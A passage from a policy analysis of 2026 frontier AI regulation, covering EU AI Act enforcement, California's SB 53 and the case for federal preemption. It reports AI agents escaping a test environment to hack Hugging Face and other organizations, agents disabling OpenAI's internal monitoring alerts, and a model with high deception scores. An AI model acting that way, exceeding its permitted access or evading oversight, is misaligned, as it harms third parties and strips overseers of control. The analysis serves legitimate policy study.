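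The EU's text is least clear on internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can use an ordinary model for purely internal processes without placing it on the market, but that this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union". A developer that ran an unreleased model only in its San Francisco offices would probably fall outside the Act, but it might not if its engineers in Dublin also used the model. California's duty to summarize internal risks doesn't depend on where the engineers work.

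A developer could write one safety framework for both California and the European Union. SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it uses international standards, and that explanation could cite the Code. The framework would also need a passage on harmful manipulation, which California doesn't require. The developer would publish a redacted version for California and send the full text to the AI Office.

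The company's lawyers might still prefer two documents, because a precise commitment that satisfies the EU's AI Office becomes a legal risk in California once the company publishes it there. It would be safer to keep the detail in the version that only the AI Office reads.

The Code also seems to have reduced the new work that SB 53 required. The major American developers other than Meta had signed at least the Code's safety chapter by August 1, 2025, about two months before Newsom signed SB 53, and had thereby committed to writing a framework for the AI Office. For them, California mostly added a requirement to publish the framework and a penalty for ignoring it.

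### The first information requests

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (July 31, 2026). It first used those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which may be when the Commission announced them. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents AI developers in the EU.

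Mondaq's article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other, which had little to do with catastrophic risk, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content. Headlines about "dozens" of companies therefore exaggerate how many were asked about safety.

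In October the inquiry narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

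Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a stricter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A duty to monitor models during testing, like the one OpenAI proposed to California in August, would address that problem more directly.

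Virkkunen also told ECO that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outside experts, so she was probably describing the Code. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

### Is Brussels the strictest venue?

Bertuzzi (2026) called the Commission the world's most prominent AI regulator in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, on the day the Commission's powers began. Judging by the legal text alone, he has a good case, because the EU's duties apply to smaller models and companies than those of any state frontier law, require developers to reduce risks as well as describe them, and carry far larger fines.

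The EU's position is weakest on what happens before a model is released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model's placement on the market, and many of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened in tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts those incidents outside the AI Office's authority. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

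The official's reading makes practical sense, since a test that breaks into somebody else's servers is no longer just a test, but it is harder to find in the text. Article 2(8) says that "testing in real world conditions" falls outside the exclusion. However, the Act elsewhere describes a plan for such testing, with objectives, a place and a duration, which sounds like a deliberate trial with real users and doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

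The Commission has a stronger argument if Europeans could already use the escaped model, because the exclusion covers only the period before release. The Commission may also struggle to fine anyone for the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered. Both companies had disclosed them by the end of July, days before its power to fine took effect.

SB 53 has no general exclusion for tests, and its framework requirement covers the internal use of unreleased models. But its narrow definition of an incident leaves out most near misses, so it does not cover the break-ins either, though for a different reason than the EU law.

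Enforcement has also been light so far. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and in November Virkkunen still described requests for information as the usual first step before a possible investigation. Three months is too short a time to call this a failure. But in June the US Commerce Department had taken two models offline worldwide with a single letter, so developers had reason to worry about Washington first.

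The Commission may lack the staff to do much more. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026, before the Commission could demand access, it had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting to test the model. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. The Commission can now legally require access and is building secure facilities for its own tests, but it will also need people who can run them.

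Pressure from the US government could make the Commission more cautious about enforcement. The Trump administration accused it in 2025 of forcing American companies to sign the Code, and President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a competition law for large digital platforms. The fine shows that the Commission will still penalize an American company, and the Commission hasn't weakened the safety duties on AI models. But it can choose whether to open a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, and it can delay one without changing the law or explaining why.

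## What happened when the state laws were tested

California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force in 2026, so it is the only one that has been tested. In its first eleven months, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating it, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in a way that the law's reporting duty did not cover. California's attorney general then sued OpenAI, but mainly under much older laws.

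### SB 53's first year

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 10, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advise on how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. They write that officials who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if officials wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose what they did, and officials check their claims.

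The authors are not neutral about this approach. Lead writer Scott Singer and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the 2025 expert report that proposed it, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Even so, they treat the work of carrying out the law as barely begun. The choices they discuss include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

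Michael Chen, one of the authors, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The state has therefore hired at least one person who knows the subject, though this appointment doesn't show how many others it has.

The public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state hasn't yet had to publish a summary. Officials may know more, since the state can share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

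Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The two public accusations against OpenAI in 2026 fit that prediction, since both came from a nonprofit that had compared OpenAI's published promises with its published test results.

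### The Midas Project's accusations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law in February, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the system it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

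OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The company had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

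The dispute exposed a practical problem with enforcing promises a company writes for itself. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework but requires it to publish and justify the new version. A developer that reinterprets the old version in a safety report can get much the same result while attracting less attention.

The September accusation is easier to assess. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which seems to be written for both Brussels and Sacramento. It deals with "systemic risk", the EU's term, and with "critical safety incidents", California's. As Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describe it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories:

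- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each tier came with its own precautions. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tiers for any of them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. On this view, the tiers added little because OpenAI had already assessed all three models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

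That answer is fair on cyber offense but poor on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. Under SB 53, following a different framework doesn't excuse a developer for breaking the one it published.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, and their results, when it releases a model. OpenAI may therefore have broken that duty if it did the assessments and left them out, or broken its own framework if it didn't do them. Its defense is probably strongest on harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it, so the state might be unable to enforce the framework's promise about it.

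The maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Three releases without tiers could count as three violations, with penalties of up to $3 million, or as twelve if each missing tier were a separate violation, with penalties of up to $12 million.

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By the end of November it had announced no SB 53 case over either accusation. Until it brings one, nobody knows how precisely a company has to follow its own framework.

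SB 53 has at least made it a legal question whether a company followed its own safety framework. In August 2025, before Governor Newsom signed the law, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could only complain then, but if xAI did the same today, the attorney general could ask a court whether that excuse was good enough.

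### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, at least one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it discovered what had happened only after Hugging Face contacted it days later.

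*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not call the break-in a critical safety incident, though many people would. The state said it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and the act's four categories make the reasons fairly clear.

- *Loss of control.* OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but there is no report that anyone was hurt, as this category requires.
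- *Tampering or theft.* This also requires an injury, and it concerns a model's weights, so breaking into a company's servers is not enough by itself.
- *Catastrophe.* Nobody has claimed that the break-in did harm on the scale the act requires.
- *Deception.* This doesn't require an injury, but the agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

Fortune (2026) summarized the duty as applying when a loss of control leads to "injuries or damages", which is broader than the law's text. Property damage counts only under the catastrophe category, and only above $1 billion.

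Deception is the only reporting category that might have applied to OpenAI. The agents escaped by exploiting technical weaknesses, which doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. If some of them also hid their actions from OpenAI's monitors, the case for reporting is much stronger, because hundreds of agents coordinating an attack is decent evidence of a greater catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't apply if OpenAI was testing something else.

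A later discovery comes closer to what the legislature had in mind. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. This happened outside a test and involved OpenAI's own monitoring. If the agents did it by deception, the only remaining question would be how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI filed a report with California is confidential.

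### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco.

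The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on stopping a public nuisance. A public nuisance harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The Civil Code has had rules on public nuisance since 1872.

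IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains how Bonta uses each law. Under unfair competition law, he argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. Under nuisance law, he argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

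Bonta chose not to base his case on SB 53, the frontier law. It does not appear in the complaint's heading or opening pages, or in press accounts of the two claims. It could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 penalizes if those policies were in OpenAI's published framework.

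Beyond that weekend's hacking, the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also describes intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems in which agents gained administrator access.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which suggests 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Still, if most of them hurt nobody, a reporting duty based on injuries might capture very few.

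Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He added that since July it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

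Pusateri's main objection was that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He has a point, since Anthropic's models had also broken into three organizations during tests and Bonta's suit names only OpenAI. But similar conduct by other companies usually isn't much of a legal defense.

### What the state could win

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, return money it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

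If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts have sometimes counted misleading statements one by one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge counted OpenAI's safety claims similarly, the total could far exceed what SB 53 allows.

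The court order probably matters more than the money. Under the two older laws, the attorney general can ask a judge to make OpenAI isolate its tests properly. SB 53 would only let him seek civil penalties, even if he proved that OpenAI had ignored its framework.

Those laws also avoid the gap in SB 53's incident definition. Bonta can argue that the public was misled and that the danger is continuing, without having to show that anyone was injured or that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

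In one respect, he is asking for something California rejected when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A San Francisco judge may still have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, under a nineteenth-century nuisance rule and without that bill's guidance on what to consider.

Public nuisance law is a shaky basis for regulating frontier AI because it is vague and courts disagree about how broadly it applies. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that three companies could be made to pay for removing lead paint from older homes because they had promoted it. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply the state's nuisance law to a company that made opioids. Both cases involved widespread injuries, while Bonta's case relies heavily on harm that might happen later. OpenAI can also argue that the known victims were particular organizations, not the public at large.

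The general laws also give other developers little advance notice of what they must do. SB 53 explicitly requires a company to publish a framework, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't specify how to build a secure testing environment. A ruling for Bonta might supply part of a standard, but a settlement might apply only to OpenAI. No court had ruled on any of his claims by late November.

One advantage of general laws over SB 53 is that Congress may find them harder to displace. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would probably end most of SB 53 but let a lawsuit like Bonta's continue, because the bill spares laws that apply to businesses generally. But OpenAI would surely argue that a court order about how it tests its models was in effect a frontier rule.

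Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he secured promises that it would prioritize safety and stay in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That leverage came from the state's oversight of charities, so he wouldn't have it over a developer that had never been a charity.

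His willingness to sue is useful evidence about the states, because California depends heavily on the AI industry and might have been expected to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital connected to the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus.

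### Did SB 53 fail?

Pho reports that Scott Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower of Wiener's two bills. His view is understandable, because the break-in was a well-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control, and it happened at a company based in San Francisco. California's frontier AI law still did not require a report, though SB 1047 probably would have.

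The reply is that SB 53 was never meant to prevent such things. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain what they do about catastrophic risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises this approach because disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets officials base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

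This defense is valid for the break-in itself, because a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents can't be expected to keep a model inside a testing environment.

It works much less well for the missing report. The same committee said the reporting system was meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" were tracked and addressed promptly. If SB 53's purpose is to gather evidence about AI risk, that should have included an escape by hundreds of agents. Instead, the attorney general learned about 80 losses of control through an investigation and is now suing partly because he couldn't get the details. I count that as a failure by the law's own standard, caused by its definition of an incident rather than its reliance on disclosure.

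The requirement to publish a framework has worked better. Because OpenAI had to make its promises public, a small nonprofit could check them against its releases and find the missing tiers. That is roughly how a disclosure law should work, but the next step requires an official to act. If the attorney general never brings a case under SB 53, companies may reasonably conclude that their frameworks are not very binding.

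Reason's argument also supports a stronger law now. The case for waiting in 2025 was that nobody knew which dangers were real. Agents escaping from tests is now a demonstrated risk, so a legislature following the evidence would at least require developers to report such escapes.

### Changes to the law since July

No amendment to SB 53's definition of an incident is known to have passed by the end of November. OpenAI called on August 21 for the law to go beyond reporting, only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing most bills that year. The two bills on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September could help outsiders verify companies' claims, but they did not change the definition.

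The legislature's new session begins on December 7. SB 53's annual review, which starts in 2027, is meant to advise legislators on which developers the act should cover, so someone will have to separately propose changing the incident definition. Wiener leaves for Congress in January, so he won't be the one to propose it.

Bonta's lawsuit could produce new duties sooner. But a court order requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests wouldn't bind Anthropic, Google or anyone else, which would give OpenAI another reason to want a statute that covers its competitors too.

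## Whether catastrophic risk belongs with the states or with Washington

If California wins its case against OpenAI, a judge in San Francisco could decide how the company tests models that people use in every state. Supporters of federal control think that decision belongs in Washington. Their case has four premises:

1. Catastrophic harm crosses state lines.
2. Only the federal government has classified information about threats and enough expert testers.
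3. Duties that differ from state to state cost money without adding safety.
4. One large state should not govern the rest of the country.

### The case for Washington

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) summarizes the economic principle that the most local government able to manage an issue should do so, as long as it bears the full effects of its own policy. No state meets that condition for catastrophic risk. About one American in nine lives in California, so if a pathogen spread evenly across the country, most of the victims would live elsewhere. California also collects much of the industry's tax revenue, which gives it a reason to regulate too little. A state without AI developers has the opposite incentive, because companies elsewhere would pay for its strict rules.

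Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House helped stop, said at the December panel Keith covered that he wants Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring his bill back, and these positions are compatible. A state law isn't enough when harm crosses state lines, but that is no reason for states to do nothing until Congress acts. A California law that made a model safer would also protect people in Ohio. Catastrophic harm crosses national borders too, and few people think Congress should therefore wait for a treaty.

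The argument from expertise is stronger. Fu and Phillips-Robins think central expertise matters most for general-purpose models and their extreme risks, and that federal agencies could attract technical staff far more easily than states. Bullock, the Institute for Law & AI researcher who criticized the June draft's preemption, adds that AI might require serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two. In Bullock's view, only the federal government could do most of that work, and it should start building the necessary staff and skills now because it can't do so in a few months.

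Bullock gives the example of Illinois's audits, where he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding because developers will choose and pay them. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. He also points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. California has since created its own scheme for vetting auditors, which suggests that states can do some of this work, though officials have until 2028 to write the criteria.

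Washington's advantage is still mostly potential. CAISI, the federal AI testing center, has a small budget and can test unreleased models only if developers volunteer them. At the December panel, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination they need. Expertise is also a better reason to give Washington a role than to exclude the states, since CAISI can test whether a model helps with weapons while California requires the developer to publish its safety framework. The case for excluding states is stronger when a state wants to decide for itself whether a model is too dangerous to release, because its officials might need classified information to judge.

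The objection to letting one large state set rules for the whole country is partly about democracy. Texans can't vote for California's legislators, but a developer that writes a safety framework for California will probably use it everywhere. California's record as a national model is also mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *These new California laws test whether we still set the national agenda* (2026) contrasts the state's long lead in pollution controls with its disastrous deregulation of energy.

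Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should restrain an outlier state only if its rule is flawed and could become the national standard. California's SB 53 may well become the national standard, but California is no longer an outlier now that New York and Illinois have copied much of its law. The law's best-documented flaw, its narrow definition of an incident, makes it too lenient. People in other states lose very little when California requires a company to publish a document.

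### What a patchwork costs

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that overriding differing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The association, which supports preemption, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

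He added two figures together:

- *Cheaper contracts: $39 billion.* CCIA's own research found that AI tools make the workers who use them 15% more productive. Wagener assumed that a single set of rules would increase adoption by 20%, and multiplied the two figures to get a 3% productivity gain. The government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and 3% of that is $39 billion.
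- *Higher tax revenue: $561 billion.* Wagener took a forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or roughly $660 billion in that year, and phased in the gain over the decade. He then applied the 17.3% of GDP that the government has historically collected.

The forecast comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The study compared an economy with AI to one without it. Wagener attributed the entire difference to preemption, which would be right only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to growth. If state laws would instead reduce that gain by a tenth, the extra tax revenue from preemption would be about $56 billion.

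Arnon also gave a "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA claims that preemption alone would save 50 percent more than its own source estimated for all of AI.

CCIA's total also depends heavily on its assumptions. Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. He then lowered his productivity figure from 25% to 15%, which cut the contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion. But he also changed how he estimated AI's effect on growth, and the extra tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion.

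Neither calculation includes the cost of complying with an actual state law. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but his data ended on July 10, before any governor had signed a frontier AI law.

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes another estimate with a similar problem. The Chamber extrapolated to the whole country from a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its AI Act, but that law mainly concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

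Differing laws can still be expensive. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that big companies can afford lawyers to deal with many sets of rules, while startups can't. This is a good argument about AI laws in general, but it applies less to the frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on large companies. Even a smaller company has substantial capital if it can pay for 10^26 computing operations.

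CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that the goal was a harmonized approach across the country, not preemption "for its own sake". The frontier laws are fairly well harmonized. His example of a conflict came from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

The cost argument is strongest against differences that protect nobody, such as New York and Illinois setting different schedules for developers to renew their registrations. It is weaker against Illinois's audits, which cost developers money but might also make them safer.

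### The case for the states

Supporters of state regulation also rely on four premises:

1. States act when Congress doesn't.
2. They can try out different designs.
3. Several enforcers are harder to capture than one.
4. Federal rules made by order can vanish overnight.

States have clearly acted first. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three states enacted frontier AI laws and Congress enacted none. Nobody on the December panel confidently predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year, not even Schruers, who wants one.

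However, a state also has to enforce its laws, and California had not announced any cases under SB 53 by the end of November. Bullock thinks that even at its best, Illinois has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. That may be true of staff and money, but a federal agency can't make developers do anything if it has no authority over them.

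The states have already produced some useful evidence about how to design these laws. SB 53 showed that a reporting duty based mostly on injuries can miss a major escape by AI agents, and Illinois's law will show whether developers can find competent auditors. But the states can't properly test which law makes AI safer. The same few developers will have to obey all three laws at once, so nobody can compare companies under Illinois's rules with companies under California's. Catastrophes are also too rare to show which law prevents more of them.

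Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the argument about capture, because he sued even though California's budget depends heavily on the industry, and he didn't need the White House's permission. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied them. A letter from the White House also helped stop Utah's bill. Only three states have frontier laws, so a developer that got its way in those three would face no other state frontier law.

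Having several enforcers can also make regulation harsher than most of them want. CCIA warns that a single hostile attorney general can halt a whole category of AI tools in one state, and sometimes nationwide if the developer can't avoid that state. One official could therefore override the judgment of the other 49, though supporters of strict rules may consider the harsher result an advantage.

President Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with one signature, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature. This difference mainly favors statutes over executive orders, not states over Washington, because Congress can pass statutes too. State statutes can also disappear quickly, as Colorado's AI Act did, and Congress could displace all three frontier laws with a single act.

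Critics of state regulation also object that state laws mostly require only disclosure. On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed to change this by publishing recommendations from a group of experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes the aim as closing a federal oversight "gap".

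These are only proposals, and Newsom's term ends in January. If the legislature enacted them, California would require much more than disclosure, but it would need many more experts to write the standards and decide when to shut a model down. The objection that one state would be governing the rest would also become much more serious, because an official in Sacramento could shut down a model that Texans use. Courts would probably scrutinize such an order more closely under the dormant Commerce Clause than a duty to publish.

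### A model trained in one state and misused in another

Suppose a large developer trains a model in California and runs it on rented computers in Virginia. A man in Ohio gets around its safeguards, uses it to make a pathogen, and kills 60 people in Ohio and Kentucky. The table shows what four of the governments involved could have done under the laws in force at the start of December 2026.

| Government | Could have known beforehand | Could have required | Could punish |
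|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer's published framework and transparency report; confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Publication of these documents, and compliance with the framework | The developer, by up to $1 million per violation, if it broke its framework, misled the public or failed to report the deaths |
| Virginia | What California made public | Nothing specific to frontier models | Probably nobody |
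| Ohio | What California made public | Nothing specific to frontier models | The man, for murder; perhaps the developer, under general laws |
| Washington | Test results, if the developer had volunteered the model; any intelligence about the man | A license before foreigners could use the model, if Commerce's disputed theory is right | The man, under federal law on biological weapons; perhaps the developer, if it had deceived customers |

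No government could have required the developer to fix the model or delay its release. California couldn't have penalized the developer under SB 53 if it had followed a weak framework and told the truth about it. The Commerce Department's export powers wouldn't have helped much either, because an American in Ohio isn't a foreign person.

If Virginia and Ohio had copied SB 53, they would have received much the same information as California and could have sought penalties after the deaths, but they couldn't have made the developer strengthen its safeguards. More states with disclosure laws would therefore have added little protection in this case. A single government with power over the release might have prevented the deaths.

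California could have had that power if it had adopted Newsom's proposed shutdown authority. The computers are in Virginia, but a California court could order the developer's staff in California to turn the model off. This would be much harder if the company moved its staff and offices to Texas. A federal order would bind the company in either state, which is probably the best argument for giving emergency powers to Washington. But if the developer had let people download the model, neither government could have recalled the copies, so a rule would have had to apply before the release.

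Now suppose the developer had noticed the man's requests a week before the attack and closed his account. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, because nobody had been hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, probably wouldn't have required one either. If a law had required the developer to tell a federal agency, investigators might have connected the account with intelligence about the man or his purchases of laboratory equipment. Ohio's police could have arrested him, but they might not have known what else to look for. Federal expertise matters here because officials can combine a company's warning with information that no state has.

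### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with federal ones. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for catastrophic risk. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. The commission issues licenses and keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

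Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism* that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as overriding state laws motivated by concerns about radiation, while leaving many other state laws on nuclear plants alone. States therefore lost control over the catastrophic risk, but a powerful federal regulator took their place. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would not have provided a federal regulator to replace the states.

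Congress took a different approach to car emissions. California issued the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that its smog was a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits, the industry asked for national standards. Carmakers had learned that they could manage two standards but not more, and in 1967 Congress agreed to override state rules on vehicle pollution but let California seek a waiver.

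Congress can also replace a state law with a weaker federal one. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker national standard that barred state labels. Experts broadly agreed that these foods posed no additional risk, so Congress had little reason to worry that a weaker rule would be unsafe, but it can't assume the same about frontier models.

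Airline deregulation is a partial exception to the pattern of replacing state rules with federal ones. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control over fares and routes and barred states from regulating them instead. Bullock considers this a legitimate choice because Congress had decided that competition should govern those matters, and it left most other state aviation laws alone. Supporters of the AI moratorium, by contrast, mostly said that Congress would write its own rules later.

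Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. AI developers have less reason to fear this than carmakers did, because the three frontier laws are so similar. That could change if California adopts Newsom's proposals and other states choose different standards.

Bullock concludes more broadly from this history that states and Washington have always divided authority over a new technology gradually, as they learned what problems it caused. In the 1880s, for example, nobody could have drawn the lines that later divided authority over electricity. Cities regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control over interstate wholesale sales.

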